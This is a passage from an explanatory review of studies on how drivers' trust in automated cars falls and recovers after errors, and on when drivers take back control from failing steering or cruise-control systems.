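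*Understanding People's Preferences for Predictions* (Dietvorst, 2025) reports 16 further studies and describes the penalty that people attach to an error *e* as *e^α*. When *α* is below 1, this has the same form as the earlier curve for diminishing sensitivity. As *α* approaches zero, people care only about whether a forecast is exactly right.

Four of the studies, with about 250 participants each, inferred these penalties from people's guesses. In one, participants saw how many spotted petals each of 35 flowers had, from none to five, and then predicted the number on the next flower. The average was 3.2, the median was 4 and the most common number was 5. The best guess is 3.2 for someone minimizing squared error and 4 for someone who minds each unit of error equally. Dietvorst calculated that 5 is the best guess for a distribution like this only if *α* is below about 2/9.

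Sixty-eight percent of participants gave an answer within half a petal of 5. Taken literally, these answers imply extreme preferences, because an *α* of 2/9 makes an error of four petals only 36 percent worse than an error of one. Similarly, 63 percent of people predicting the next star rating for a phone charger answered close to the most common rating. Only 41 percent of those predicting a flight's departure time answered close to the most common time.

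Another possible explanation for the guesses is that people asked for a number assume they should try to be right, so they name the most likely outcome without thinking about the size of their errors. Dietvorst acknowledges that such norms of conversation may contribute. Confusion is a less likely explanation, because people who scored higher on a short numeracy test were more likely to choose the most common outcome. In two other studies that measured reactions to errors of different sizes more directly, each additional unit of error again mattered less. In experiments with money at stake, people also preferred statistical models built to be right often over models built to avoid large errors.

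In the extreme case of diminishing sensitivity, any error lowers trust by the full amount, and larger errors lower it no further. This is a threshold rule with the threshold at the smallest possible error. The 2017 hypothesis puts the threshold among larger errors, so the two rules make opposite predictions about small mistakes.

### Why a drifting car may be different

Forecasters lose the most trust when they go from making no error to making some error. That step has no clear counterpart on the road, because a car is never exactly in the center of its lane. The nearest equivalent may be when a driver first sees the car wander, which depends on the driver's attention and eyesight. Dietvorst's participants didn't have to detect errors this way, because a forecast and its outcome are both numbers.

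Dietvorst's reasons for diminishing sensitivity apply to cars to different degrees. One is that people perceive the difference between errors of 0 and 2 more easily than between errors of 20 and 22. Something similar may be true of drifts that drivers see, although the research on steering wheels found that people could feel a change in torque almost as well when the wheel was already pulling. Another possible reason is that people remember errors in rough categories such as right, almost right and wrong. Drivers could easily remember rides in a similar way, as steady, loose or frightening. A third is that small errors matter when forecasters compete, because they decide who wins, but this has no obvious equivalent for someone supervising a car.

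The biggest difference between Dietvorst's studies and driving is that a car's errors can have consequences. Dietvorst mainly studied what he calls pure predictions, where an error has no further effect. Forecasting five petals for a flower that has one does no harm. In a car, sensitivity to further error could diminish over the first part of a drift and increase again as the car nears the line or an oncoming truck. The power law found in the simulator shows no such increase, but the drivers there were in no danger.

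The forecasting research also conflicts with the claim that unpredictable faults do more harm to trust. For example, one car might always be 10 centimeters off center, while another steers perfectly through nine bends and then drifts 90 centimeters in the tenth, putting its wheels on the line. The second car has the smaller average error, 9 centimeters. If dissatisfaction grows with the square root of the error, the second car also causes far less dissatisfaction, an average of 0.9 compared with 3.2 for the first. But a driver who cared about predictability or safety would choose the first car.

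Most drivers would surely agree with that choice if they had seen both cars drift. But on a trip of five bends, if the large drift is equally likely to come in any bend, a driver has a 59 percent chance of never seeing it. That driver would see no errors, while the driver of the other car would see a small one in every bend, so trust ratings at the end of the trip would be higher for the more dangerous car.

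## How trust drops and recovers after a failure

A person who rates their trust in a self-driving car ten seconds after it swerves will probably give a different rating an hour later, even if the car has driven normally in between. The measured drop in trust therefore depends partly on when researchers ask for the rating.

### Lee and Moray's model

In Lee and Moray's 1992 experiment, participants ran a simulated milk plant 60 times over three days and rated their trust from 1 to 10 after each run, according to *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021). Trust rose slightly while the pumps worked and fell sharply when a pump failed in run 26 and again in run 40. *Dynamic Human Trust Modeling of Autonomous Agents With Varying Capability and Strategy* (Dekarske, Kong and Joshi, 2024) adds that the pump failed for a single run on one day and for every run on another.

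Lee and Moray fitted an equation to the ratings in which trust depends on its own previous value as well as on recent events. Raeth and Reising (1998), in *Building the LEM2\*R3 Model of Pilot Trust and Dynamic Workload Allocation*, give coefficients that work out as

*T(t) = 0.570·T(t − 1) − 0.740·F(t) + 0.296·F(t − 1) + 0.062·P(t) − 0.013·P(t − 1)*

Here *T* is trust, *P* is the plant's performance as a percentage of the best possible, and *F* is the size of the fault, coded from 0 (no fault) to 4 (the largest). The current run is *t* and the previous run is *t* − 1.

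The first term carries 57 percent of the previous run's trust into the current one. A fault lowers trust immediately, but the positive coefficient of 0.296 means that some of it returns in the next run. If the fault also spoils the milk, trust falls further because performance drops. Events from two or more runs back didn't improve the fit, so they affect current trust only through the trust that carries over.

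The next table applies these coefficients to a hypothetical plant that performs at 70 percent, where trust settles at 7.98. The pump's flow is then off by 15 percent (code 1) or 35 percent (code 4).

| Run | 15% fault, one run | 35% fault, one run | 35% fault, one run, performance falls to 50% | 15% fault that persists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the fault | 7.98 | 7.98 | 7.98 | 7.98 |
| Fault begins | 7.24 | 5.02 | 3.78 | 7.24 |
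| One run later | 7.85 | 7.47 | 7.03 | 7.11 |
| Two runs later | 7.91 | 7.69 | 7.44 | 7.04 |
| Three runs later | 7.94 | 7.81 | 7.67 | 7.00 |

If performance holds up, 83 percent of the lost trust returns in the first run after the fault clears, whatever the size of the fault. Trust after the two faults differs by 2.22 points at first, but by only 0.38 points one run later. A small fault that persists soon lowers trust more than a large one that has cleared. After one more run, the operator whose pump is always 15 percent off trusts it less (7.11) than the operator whose pump was 35 percent off in the previous run (7.47).

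The model can't predict trust at every level of performance. At 100 percent, trust would settle at 11.4 on a ten-point scale.

### What the fault codes can show about size

The trust equation from Lee and Moray's experiment codes faults of 15, 20, 30 and 35 percent as 1 to 4, and each step up lowers trust by 0.74 points. The first 15 percentage points of error therefore lower trust as much as the five between 30 and 35. Other researchers cite this experiment, among others, as evidence that operators become less sensitive as errors get larger, but the equation doesn't support that and is closer to showing the reverse.

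But the coding produces this pattern. Lee and Moray ranked the faults and spaced the ranks equally, so the equation had to give each step the same effect. Finding the shape of the curve would require fitting the original ratings against the percentages, and Raeth and Reising recommend this. They wanted to use the model to predict how far a fighter pilot would trust a cockpit aid, so they extended the codes to cover faults up to 100 percent. They admit that this risks treating ranks as measurements.

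They also learned from Moray that no operator had seen a constant 15 percent error. The faults combined a constant error with random variation, and the coded size was only the average. Operators could have lost trust because of the variation rather than the average, since Lee and See note that unpredictable faults do more harm than constant ones.

John Lee's *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (1992) reports four experiments with the plant. Both brief and continuous faults affected trust over several runs. Trust, self-confidence and each person's general bias for or against automation together accounted for 61 to 87 percent of the variation in how much operators used the automatic controllers. Operators also checked automation more often when they didn't trust it.

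### Roadworks on the fourth drive

*Whose Drive Is It Anyway?* (Mishler, 2019) compared three ways a car could respond to the same hazard. In the study, 122 undergraduates took seven short drives in a simulated car that steered and braked by itself while they kept their hands on the wheel, and they filled in a trust questionnaire after each drive. At the end of the fourth drive, roadworks blocked the lane. For 38 people, the car changed lanes safely. For 42, it beeped about six seconds before the roadworks as a signal to take over. For the other 42, it drove straight on without a warning.

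Ninety-eight percent of the people who heard the beeps avoided a crash, compared with 38 percent of those who got no warning. Both groups then trusted the car less than the people whose car had changed lanes by itself. Trust did not differ significantly between the two groups (p = 0.229), although Mishler had expected the failure without a warning to reduce trust more.

Rough estimates from the test statistics put trust about 0.67 standard deviations lower after the takeover request, and 0.93 lower after the silent failure, than in the group whose car made no error. By these estimates, a warning that let nearly everyone escape unharmed lowered trust about 70 percent as much as a failure in which most people crashed. But the true gap between the two could be as large as 0.7 standard deviations, or the takeover request could even have lowered trust slightly more. With 42 people in each group,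 the experiment had an 80 percent chance of detecting a gap only if it was about 0.6 standard deviations or more.

Under the SAE definitions, a car that asks for help at its limits is working as designed. Mishler suggests that drivers may not have seen it that way, because the beeps came with no explanation of why the car needed help. The car had handled several hazards by itself on every earlier drive, so a sudden request to take over could easily have looked like a malfunction.

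Trust rose during the three flawless drives that followed, mostly in the first of them. It returned to its level before the first drive of the experiment, but stayed below that of people who had never seen an error. People who had experienced the silent failure also rated the remaining drives as more difficult than the no-error group did, although the drives were identical. Mishler and Chen (2020), in *The rise, fall, and repair of trust for automated driving systems*, note that the usual ratings before and after an experiment would not show such changes in trust.

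The instructions may have made the recovery look slower than it was. Mishler told participants to rate the system as a whole, based on all the drives so far. Suppose a driver's trust during each drive is 6, falls to 2 on the fourth drive, then returns to 6 on the fifth and stays there. If she reports the average so far, her ratings from the third drive onward are 6, 5, 5.2, 5.3 and 5.4. Her trust falls by four points and recovers in one drive, but her ratings fall by only one point and are still below 6 at the end of the experiment.

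### Two swerves and eight ratings

In *How Can I Trust You?* (Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek, 2025), forty people took three drives of about 15 minutes each in a simulated Level 3 car and could watch YouTube videos while the car drove. Eight times per drive, they said aloud how much they trusted the system at that moment, on a scale from 1 to 7. Eye-tracking glasses recorded how much they watched the road.

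On the third drive, the car swerved into the neighboring lane twice, for about 20 seconds each time. Half of the participants experienced this early in the drive and half late. Trust fell by an average of 31 percent after an early swerve and 35 percent after a late one, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.629). In the early group, trust then rose over several ratings and recovered fully after roughly ten minutes of normal driving.

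The second swerve in the early group was as large as the first, but it seems to have lowered trust very little. Ten seconds after it ended, ratings were significantly higher than before it. In Lee and Moray's equation, by contrast, the same fault lowers trust by the same amount every time. These drivers probably learned less from the second swerve than from the first.

Ebinger and colleagues attribute the slow recovery to people's mental models, their understanding of how a system works. An unexpected failure contradicts the model at once, but the driver needs time to revise it. They also cite evidence that trust falls less after a failure when drivers have an explanation for it. That might help explain why the unexplained beeps in Mishler's study had such a strong effect, though Mishler mentions an experiment in which explaining takeover requests made no difference to trust.

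Drivers watched the road more after the first swerve, but their monitoring dropped back as fast as it had risen, while their trust ratings were still climbing. Ebinger and colleagues had usable eye-tracking data from only 19 people, so they can't say whether trust and monitoring recover at different speeds. If they do, a driver could go back to watching videos while still giving the car a lower trust rating than before the swerve.

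A driver whose trust recovers fully after a failure may be overtrusting the car. Ebinger and colleagues describe the drivers in their study as adjusting well to a system that was working again, and recommend helping drivers to regain trust sooner. But nobody had repaired the car or told the drivers why it had swerved. A car that swerves at random, once every ten minutes on average, has a 37 percent chance of getting through any given ten minutes without a swerve, so ten minutes without one are weak evidence that the problem has gone.

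Trust also recovered only relative to its level at the start of the drive. In Mishler's study, trust grew over the first three drives without errors. Ebinger's drivers might likewise have ended the third drive with more trust than they started with if the car had never swerved. If so, the swerves left them with less trust than they would otherwise have had, which the ratings don't show.

### What one rating can miss

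Researchers may disagree about how takeover requests affect trust because they measure it at different times. Mishler describes two experiments in which people rated their trust at the end, after three requests, and it was no lower than at the start. In another experiment, researchers asked right after each request and found small losses that later disappeared. All three results are compatible with trust dropping briefly after every request.

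Waiting to ask people about their trust also makes it harder to detect whether the size of an error matters. Suppose that ratings for the two milk plant faults vary between people with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. A researcher who asks during the faulty run needs about nine people per group for an 80 percent chance of detecting that the larger fault reduces trust more. A researcher who waits until after one more run needs about 250 per group. An ordinary experiment with a questionnaire at the end would therefore probably find no difference, and researchers might conclude that people don't care how large an error is.

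A trust rating taken immediately after an error can capture a fright that hardly affects how the person uses the car afterward. Whether a driver will supervise the car properly next week depends more on the trust that remains. A study of error size needs a rating ten seconds after the error and another after a period of normal driving, because the two measure different things.

Even repeated trust ratings can miss the lasting effects of early experience on behavior. Ayoub, Avetisyan and colleagues (2021), in *An Investigation of Drivers' Dynamic Situational Trust in Conditionally Automated Driving*, showed 42 students ten videos in which a simulated car either always succeeded or always failed. The students then watched 20 more in which it failed once, four times or six times. Their trust ratings soon matched how often the car was now failing, whichever videos they had seen first, but their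 choices about whether to take over still depended on the first ten videos.

### Whether minor failures cost little trust

Researchers often state that minor failures reduce trust slightly and major ones reduce it a lot. Mishler repeats this plausible claim in his introduction, with a crash as the example of a major error, but his experiment is a poor test of it. The hazard, the road and the time available were the same for everyone, which is a strength, but the silent failure differed from the takeover request by coming without a warning and usually ending in a crash. Neither difference concerns how far the car strayed from its correct path, since it failed to avoid the same roadworks in both cases.

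He could have learned a little more by comparing the trust of the 26 people who crashed after the silent failure with that of the 16 who didn't, since the car made the same error for both groups. The comparison would still have been imperfect, though, as people who trusted the car more to begin with may have crashed because they reacted later.

Ebinger's experiment included both slight and strong swerves, but it didn't isolate the effect of their size. The slight swerves, toward the lane marking, came on a separate drive in heavy rain and poor visibility, and participants believed that half of their pay depended on how well they drove. Trust on that drive averaged 3.77, 34 percent lower than the 5.72 on a sunny drive without swerves. Trust fell by about the same percentage after a strong swerve in good weather, but that doesn't show that the size of a swerve makes no difference. The rain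 and the pay incentive probably lowered trust on the drive with slight swerves. The percentages also measure different things, since the first compares averages over whole drives and the second is a change from one rating to the next.

Jieun Lee tested a Level 2 car in a driving simulator for the thesis that also contains the milk plant replication. She concluded that people probably attend more to whether a failure involves a critical risk than to its type. She also found that trust recovered when the system then worked without errors. *Developing human-machine trust* (Abe, Lee and colleagues, 2021), the published version of the driving study, reports that some drivers received more detailed information about the system beforehand than others.

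If Lee is right about risk, people should lose more trust when a car drifts 20 centimeters toward a truck than when it drifts 60 centimeters toward an empty shoulder. Danger would then predict the loss of trust better than the physical size of the error does. But her conclusion is about types of failure, and two types can be equally large or equally dangerous. It doesn't show how much trust people lose when the same kind of failure gets bigger.

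The best evidence that an error's consequences affect trust separately from the error itself comes from outside driving. Yang and colleagues had 75 people try to recognize pictures they had seen earlier. In each of 40 rounds, participants made a choice, received advice from an automated aid, and made a final choice. Wrong advice reduced trust more when the final choice was also wrong. The aid had made the same mistake either way, so the extra loss of trust came from the outcome. But the researchers didn't control the outcome, which depended on whether the person took the bad advice, and people who ignored it had less reason to feel let down.

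The effect of a failure's severity is also hard to separate from the effect of noticing it, which may have been a problem in the experiment with false explanations. Payre and colleagues suggest that their ransomware message reduced trust more than the missing turn signals did because it was easier to notice.

None of these driving experiments isolates the effect of an error's size on trust. The simulator study of steering deadbands came closer, but it measured trust in cars that always wandered by a certain amount, not how people react when a steady car suddenly fails.

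A fairly simple experiment could separate the size of an error from its danger. Each driver would experience one silent drift, in good weather and with eyes on the road. One group would see the car drift 20 centimeters toward a barrier 60 centimeters away, and another would see it drift 80 centimeters toward a barrier 120 centimeters away. Both cars would stop 40 centimeters short, so any difference in trust would come mainly from the size of the drift. Because a bigger drift in the same time is also faster, a third group would see the same 80-centimeter drift take four times as long, matching the speed of the 20-centimeter drift.

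## When drivers take back control

How soon drivers take over, and how strongly they then steer or brake, may vary gradually with the size of the car's error. A study that records only whether people took over by a certain time can therefore count a slow response as no response.

### Steering failures in a simulated bend

Mole and colleagues measured how the severity of a silent steering failure affects when drivers take over. They recruited 20 staff and students at the University of Leeds and excluded one who kept moving the wheel during automated steering. The simulated car traveled at 8 meters per second (about 29 km/h) on an empty road 3 meters wide, which ran straight for two seconds and then curved steadily. The researchers told participants to make sure the car stayed within the road edges. Participants rested their hands loosely on the wheel and took over by pulling a paddle behind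 it.

Each trial lasted 15 seconds. Between five and nine seconds in, the automation began to steer slightly too much or too little for the bend, and kept doing so. The researchers graded each failure by the time to lane crossing when the failure began, which ranged from 2.2 to 19.5 seconds across 28 versions. Four versions came up repeatedly, and the researchers mixed in the other 24 so that participants couldn't memorize a few failures. Each person completed 192 trials.

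In half of the trials, participants also did a mental task that didn't require them to look at anything. They listened to a stream of letters, pressed a button whenever they heard one of two target letters, and reported at the end how often each had come up.

In 2.5 percent of trials, participants took over before anything had gone wrong. The researchers left these trials out, but the figure gives a rough idea of how often participants mistook normal driving for a failure.

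### Slower takeovers, with more time to spare

For drivers without the listening task, the average result was close to a straight line:

*time left at takeover = 0.33 + 0.36 × time available at failure*

Both times are in seconds. If the car would leave the road two seconds after the failure, the average driver takes over with 0.33 + 0.72 = 1.05 seconds left, or 0.95 seconds after the failure began. If the car would leave the road after 4.7 seconds, the average driver takes over after 2.7 seconds, with about 2.0 left. Drivers take almost three times as long to respond to the milder failure, but they have nearly twice as much time left when they take over.

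If drivers always reacted after the same delay, each extra second available would leave them one more second when they took over, and the line would have a slope of 1. If they always waited until the same amount of time was left, the slope would be 0. Godthelp's drivers, whom he had told to ignore errors for as long as they comfortably could, came close to a slope of 0. The drivers in Leeds used 64 percent of each extra second and had 36 percent left when they took over, so they took over with more time left when the failure was mild than when it was severe.

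The next table applies the line to the four repeated failures. The last column is a rough calculation. It assumes that the car starts in the middle of the road and that its sideways drift grows with the square of time, as it does when a car keeps turning at slightly the wrong rate.

| Time available | Error in turning rate | Takeover after | Time left | Sideways drift at takeover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
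| 2.23 s | 5.73° per second | 1.1 s | 1.1 s | about 36 cm |
| 4.68 s | 1.20° per second | 2.7 s | 2.0 s | about 49 cm |
| 7.12 s | 0.52° per second | 4.2 s | 2.9 s | about 53 cm |
| 9.55 s | 0.30° per second | 5.8 s | 3.8 s | about 55 cm |

Drivers also corrected mild failures more gently. How far they turned the wheel followed a power law, in which halving the time left made the turn about 1.8 times as large. A driver would typically turn the wheel about 34 degrees with 1.05 seconds left and about 20 degrees with 2.0 seconds left.

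Individual takeovers varied a lot around these averages. For a given failure, the standard deviation of the time left at takeover was about 30 percent of its mean. Of this variation, 61 percent came from the same person responding differently from one trial to the next, and 35 percent came from differences between people. So even one driver facing one kind of failure doesn't always take over at the same point. The listening task made only a small difference by comparison. People doing it took over with about a tenth of a second less to spare and turned the wheel about 12 percent less than others with the same time left.

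Participants hardly ever left the road, but conditions were easy. There was no traffic and nothing else to look at, and participants must soon have learned that something would go wrong in almost every trial. Mole and colleagues used their model to estimate how often a driver would take over with less than half a second left, which is probably too late to stay on the road. For a failure that allows two seconds, the estimate was 1.3 percent, or 4.4 percent with the listening task. They regard these figures as a best case. They cite evidence that people take about a second longer to respond to a takeover they aren't expecting. They calculate that a delay of that length would put the car out of its lane in more than three-quarters of failures in which it drives straight on at a typical rural or motorway bend. Drivers who have already used half of the available time don't have another second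 to spare, and a driver whose attention has lapsed after half an hour of monitoring may need more than that.

### Trials that ended too soon

In 14.4 percent of the trials that Mole and colleagues analyzed, the driver had not taken over when the trial ended at 15 seconds. These drivers might have taken over later if the trial had continued, so we can't conclude that they ignored the errors.

The mildest failure left 19.5 seconds before the car would reach the edge. According to the fitted line, an average driver would take back control about 12 seconds after the failure began. But every failure began at least five seconds into the trial, so participants had at most ten seconds to respond before the screen went blank. If a driver hadn't taken over by then, the trial couldn't show whether they had missed the drift or had seen it and were waiting for a good moment to correct it.

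When a recording ends before the driver takes over, statisticians call the observation censored. The driver would have taken over after the recording ended, if at all, and the researchers' model treated the observation that way. Other ways of handling it can be badly misleading. Suppose four drivers would respond to a mild failure after 6, 8, 10 and 12 seconds, but the recording stops after nine. If a researcher counts the last two as not responding, half of the drivers seem to have ignored the error. If the researcher drops them, the average response time comes out as seven seconds instead of nine.

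The first of these mistakes can also make a threshold appear where there is none. Everyone responds to a severe failure before the recording stops, but few people respond to a mild one in that time, so the takeover rate rises steeply between the two. The 2017 hypothesis predicts such a step, but this one would move toward milder failures if the trials were longer.

The cut-off trials don't prove that the drivers would have acted, either. The estimate of 12 seconds assumes that the line continues beyond the responses the researchers could observe, and some participants may not have noticed the slowest drifts. Only longer trials could show whether they would have acted. The 2017 experiment had less of this problem because drivers had no reason to brake after the car had crossed the second intersection.

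### Adding up errors or waiting for a threshold

Mole and colleagues suggest that their drivers may have been adding up the error over time, as in the accumulator account, instead of waiting for it to reach a fixed size. Either rule makes drivers slower to respond to milder failures, because a small error takes longer to add up and a slowly growing one takes longer to reach the fixed size. The rules differ in how large the error is when the driver acts.

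If two cars start to turn away from the direction of the road, one at 4 degrees per second and the other at 1 degree per second, a driver who takes over at a fixed error of 3 degrees will do so after 0.75 seconds in the first car and 3 seconds in the second. Another driver takes over once the error has accumulated to 2 degree-seconds. One degree-second is an error of 1 degree lasting for one second. She takes over from the first car after 1 second, when it is 4 degrees off, and from the second after 2 seconds, when it is 2 degrees off.

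The drivers in Leeds were more like the second driver. When the average driver took over, the car was pointing roughly 5 or 6 degrees off course in the most severe of the repeated failures and less than 2 degrees off in the mildest, so a fixed threshold for the car's direction can't explain both results.

A fixed threshold for sideways drift does much better, though, because at a constant speed, a car's drift is proportional to its accumulated error in direction. At 8 meters per second, 2 degree-seconds amount to about 28 centimeters of drift in both of the imaginary cars. A driver who waits for 28 centimeters of drift will always take over at the same moment as one who adds up 2 degree-seconds, so takeover times alone can't distinguish them.

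Judging by the rough figures in the table, average drift at takeover only varied between about 36 and 55 centimeters, while the error in the turning rate varied nineteenfold. From the same takeovers, a researcher who measured drift might report a loose threshold of about half a meter, while one who measured the steering fault would report that drivers respond to faults of every size, given enough time. The 2017 hypothesis fits a small, persistent steering fault poorly because a driver who is watching sees the error grow. The false "two" in the 2017 experiment was over in a moment and never got worse.

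### When the cruise control doesn't brake

Bianchi Piccinini, Lehtonen and colleagues (2019), in *How Do Drivers Respond to Silent Automation Failures?*, studied braking instead of steering. Their 49 drivers followed a white van at 100 km/h in a simulator that moved to match the picture. On the first drive they used ordinary cruise control, which holds a set speed and never brakes for traffic. On the second they used adaptive cruise control, which also keeps the car's distance from the vehicle in front. The van braked six times on each drive. On the second drive, the adaptive system failed to respond the third and sixth times, without warning the driver.

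The size of the error here is the amount of braking the system left out. The van slowed at 3.0, 3.5 or 4.0 m/s², depending on the group. Drivers braked later when the van braked more gently (p < 0.01), just as the drivers in Leeds were slower to correct milder steering failures. Drivers also braked later with the adaptive system than with ordinary cruise control, though the difference was smaller at the adaptive system's second failure than at its first.

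The researchers modeled this with an accumulator. As a driver gets closer to the van, its image grows, an effect known as looming. The rate of growth divided by the size of the image is roughly one over the time to collision, so a looming of 0.2 per second means that a crash is about five seconds away. The accumulated evidence *A* changes according to

*dA/dt = k·ε(t) − m + noise*

where *ε* is the looming that the driver didn't expect, *k* determines how strongly it counts, and *m* stands for any other evidence for or against braking. The driver brakes when *A* reaches 1.

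The researchers had two explanations for the delay with adaptive cruise control. Drivers may expect the system to brake and so discount the looming they would see if it were working, or supervising a machine may make them less alert, which lowers *k*. With ordinary cruise control, the best-fitting value of *k* was 4.8. Ignoring *m* and the noise, a driver with that *k* brakes after about one second if unexpected looming is a steady 0.2. If he regards half of that looming as normal because he thinks the system is handling it, he brakes after about two seconds. If he expects no looming but his *k* has fallen to 1.6, the value that fitted the second drive, he brakes after about three seconds.

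Neither explanation was clearly better. The version with lower alertness matched the spread of braking times better, but only after the researchers had fitted a new *k*. The version with expectations predicted the average times on the second drive using only values from the first. Afterward, 27 drivers said they had realized something was wrong because the system didn't brake as they had expected, which also favors this version. And 25 minutes of driving may be too short to reduce alertness much.

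The experiment is weaker evidence that drivers accumulate anything at all. Before running it, the researchers compared their models with an existing one in which drivers brake 1.5 seconds after the time to collision falls to four seconds. This fixed-threshold model predicted braking times for the adaptive system that were very similar to those from the researchers' own models.

Nine of the 49 drivers said they hadn't noticed any failure. The analysis seems to include braking times for everyone, so these nine apparently braked because the van was getting close, without realizing that the system should have braked for them. They therefore had no reason to trust the system less, which might matter the next time it failed.

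The order of the drives may also have affected the results. Everyone drove with ordinary cruise control first and had already braked for the van six times before using adaptive cruise control, so the true delay with adaptive cruise control could be longer than the one observed. A delay also appears with other hazards. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* reports that people began to steer or brake significantly later, and with less time to collision, when using a hands-off Level 2 system than when driving themselves.

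### Taking over from a car that is driving safely

Drivers also take over when the car has made no error. In *Drivers trust, acceptance, and takeover behaviors in fully automated vehicles*, Ma and Zhang used a questionnaire to select 16 aggressive and 16 defensive drivers. Half of each group rode in a simulated car that drove aggressively, and half in one that drove defensively. The aggressive car drove faster through the city, took corners faster and braked later. Participants could switch to manual driving at any time by pressing a button, but neither car would have crashed without intervention.

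Defensive drivers took over from the aggressive car an average of 3.0 times each, but from the defensive car only once. Aggressive drivers took over 2.0 times from the aggressive car and 2.75 times from the defensive one. Defensive drivers took over because they felt uncomfortable, unsafe or anxious, while aggressive drivers mostly wanted to go faster or preferred to drive themselves.

The result for defensive drivers is plausible but rests on eight people in each car. Ma and Zhang also seem to have analyzed each person's four stretches of driving as if they came from four different people, which makes chance differences look more significant than they are. The result for aggressive drivers is weaker still, because one person accounted for at least nine of the 22 takeovers from the defensive car. Ma and Zhang report that aggressive drivers took over from that car significantly more often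 than defensive drivers did, but their test value (t = 0.94) gives a p-value of about 0.35, which is not significant.

Personal limits were clearest at intersections. When the aggressive car approached a stop line without slowing enough for them, defensive drivers took control an average of 6.8 seconds before the line and aggressive drivers 4.4 seconds before it (p = 0.01). The car behaved the same way for both groups, so if drivers had a threshold for taking over, it was based on how far the car's driving departed from their own.

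Ma and Zhang mention an earlier simulator experiment in which people rode through intersections in a fully automated car with an aggressive, moderate or conservative style, and pressed the brake or the accelerator when they were dissatisfied. The analysis used a two-part statistical model to separate how often people pressed a pedal from how hard they pressed it. People braked more often and harder with the aggressive style, and pressed the accelerator more often and harder with the conservative one. But the difference between the car's style and the person's own affected how often people braked and had little effect on how hard they did so.

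An average over everyone would have blurred the difference between how often drivers brake and how hard. Suppose drivers brake on one ride in ten when the car's style is close to their own and on four in ten when it is very different, pressing the pedal 40 percent of the way down each time. Average braking over all rides then rises from 4 to 16 percent, although nobody has pressed any harder. The decision to brake seems to depend partly on taste, while how hard drivers brake may depend more on what the traffic requires. Similarly, in the bend in Leeds, how far drivers turned the wheel depended closely on how much time was left.

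In Ma and Zhang's data, trust affected takeovers only indirectly, through how acceptable people found the car's driving. People who trusted the car more found its driving more acceptable, and those who found it more acceptable took over less. Each additional point of acceptance on a nine-point scale was associated with about 21 percent fewer takeovers. However, participants gave these ratings after each stretch of driving, so taking over may have lowered their ratings, rather than low ratings leading them to take over.

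Drivers sometimes take over even when the car makes no errors, and how often they do so depends on the driver. A study comparing small and large errors therefore also needs a group that experiences no errors, and it helps to know how the people in that group drive.

### Watching the hazard and still crashing

Under the 2017 hypothesis, people also recognize larger errors, which implies that they will act on them. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) tested this with 106 drivers and a real car on a test track in Sweden. The car drove itself almost perfectly for 30 minutes behind another vehicle, which then swerved to reveal either a garbage bag or a stationary inflatable car in the lane. At 70 km/h, drivers had about three seconds before reaching the object. The car braked by itself for 30 of them. The other 76 had to steer or brake, and 21 of these (28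 percent) crashed while looking at the object.

All 76 drivers knew that they had to supervise the car and intervene when necessary, and 60 had attended a training session about its limits, including that it might not cope with objects in the lane. Sixteen of those 60 still crashed. Reminders from the car kept drivers' eyes on the road but didn't prevent the crashes.

Victor and colleagues call the problem an expectation mismatch. The drivers saw the object but expected the car to deal with it, so they didn't understand that they had to act. One of them was about to steer but thought the car would avoid the bag. *Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2021) reanalyzed the same 76 drives and cites interviews in which 95 percent of the drivers who crashed said they had expected the car to act. About a third of them never put their hands on the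 wheel during the event, and about half never began to steer.

Making drivers keep their hands on the wheel didn't reduce crashes. Nine of the 30 drivers who had to do this crashed, compared with 12 of the 46 who didn't have to.

All 21 drivers who crashed said they had trusted the car to handle the situation, and nobody with medium or low trust crashed. Drivers with high trust began to steer about 1.1 seconds before reaching the object, and those with low trust about 1.9 seconds before. That difference is close to the extra second of delay that made the outcome so much worse in the calculations by Mole and colleagues. But 25 of the 46 drivers with high trust avoided the object, so trust alone doesn't explain the crashes. The drivers also rated their trust after the event, so some may have inferred it from having sat still, much as people seem to have inferred their trust in the evacuation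 robot from having followed it.

The two objects allow a rough test of size. Among the 60 drivers with the same training, those who met the stationary car showed surprise about 8.5 seconds before reaching it, and those who met the bag about 6.5 seconds before (p = 0.003). They could react this early because the object was briefly visible on a curve before the vehicle ahead hid it again. So the larger object was easier to notice, as the hypothesis would predict. But eight of the 30 drivers in each group crashed. With groups this small, the true crash rates could still differ by 20 percentage points in either direction, but the results show no sign that noticing the hazard two seconds sooner prevented crashes.

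Some of the drivers may have sat still for good reasons. They knew they were in an experiment on a closed track, and some said that hitting the object probably wouldn't have been dangerous. All the drivers worked for Volvo, as did the researchers, and may have trusted the car more than other people would.

In one of the experiments, on a track, the car also drifted slowly into the empty neighboring lane halfway through the drive. Six of the 16 drivers did nothing, and the car returned by itself after 8 to 18 seconds. On the highway in Phoenix, all 18 drivers steered back when their car drifted toward the shoulder. Waiting was more reasonable on the track because the lane was empty, but a drift across a whole lane is far larger than anything the drivers in Leeds left uncorrected.

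Pipkorn and colleagues explain the late responses with an idea that Bianchi Piccinini and colleagues applied to cruise control: people accumulate evidence only from what they don't expect. A driver who expects the car to swerve at the last moment has no reason to see the approaching object as an error until that moment has passed, when it may be too late to steer around it.

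## Evidence from real cars and public roads

Volunteers in an experiment supervise a car for an hour or two, while owners may supervise the same system in traffic every day for years, and the errors they encounter are unplanned. Owners' experience is more informative about ordinary driving, but it is harder to interpret because errors that cause no trouble usually go unmeasured.

### Takeovers on YouTube

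Song and Shangguan (2024), in *The Moment That The Driver Takes Over*, studied 50 clips, 12 hours in all, of 24 YouTubers testing self-driving cars, mostly Teslas running Full Self-Driving. They used conversation analysis, which involves examining what people say and do moment by moment to work out why they do it just then.

Drivers typically stepped in for one of four reasons: the car got too close to the vehicle ahead, drove at an unsuitable speed, chose the wrong lane, or failed to yield to a pedestrian. They treated the car's movements as signs of what would happen next. In San Francisco, a driver with his hands off the wheel was talking about software prices when the car approached another vehicle. He steered away, explained that he had felt "a little bit too close to that car there", and let the system continue. He then praised it for driving so well. He had stepped in before a collision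 was imminent, and one might never have happened.

In another clip, a car crept through a construction zone. The driver said it was being maybe a little too cautious, and when it stopped, he pressed the accelerator lightly to correct an error that put nobody in danger. A light press doesn't switch the system off, so a researcher who counted only takeovers would have missed the correction.

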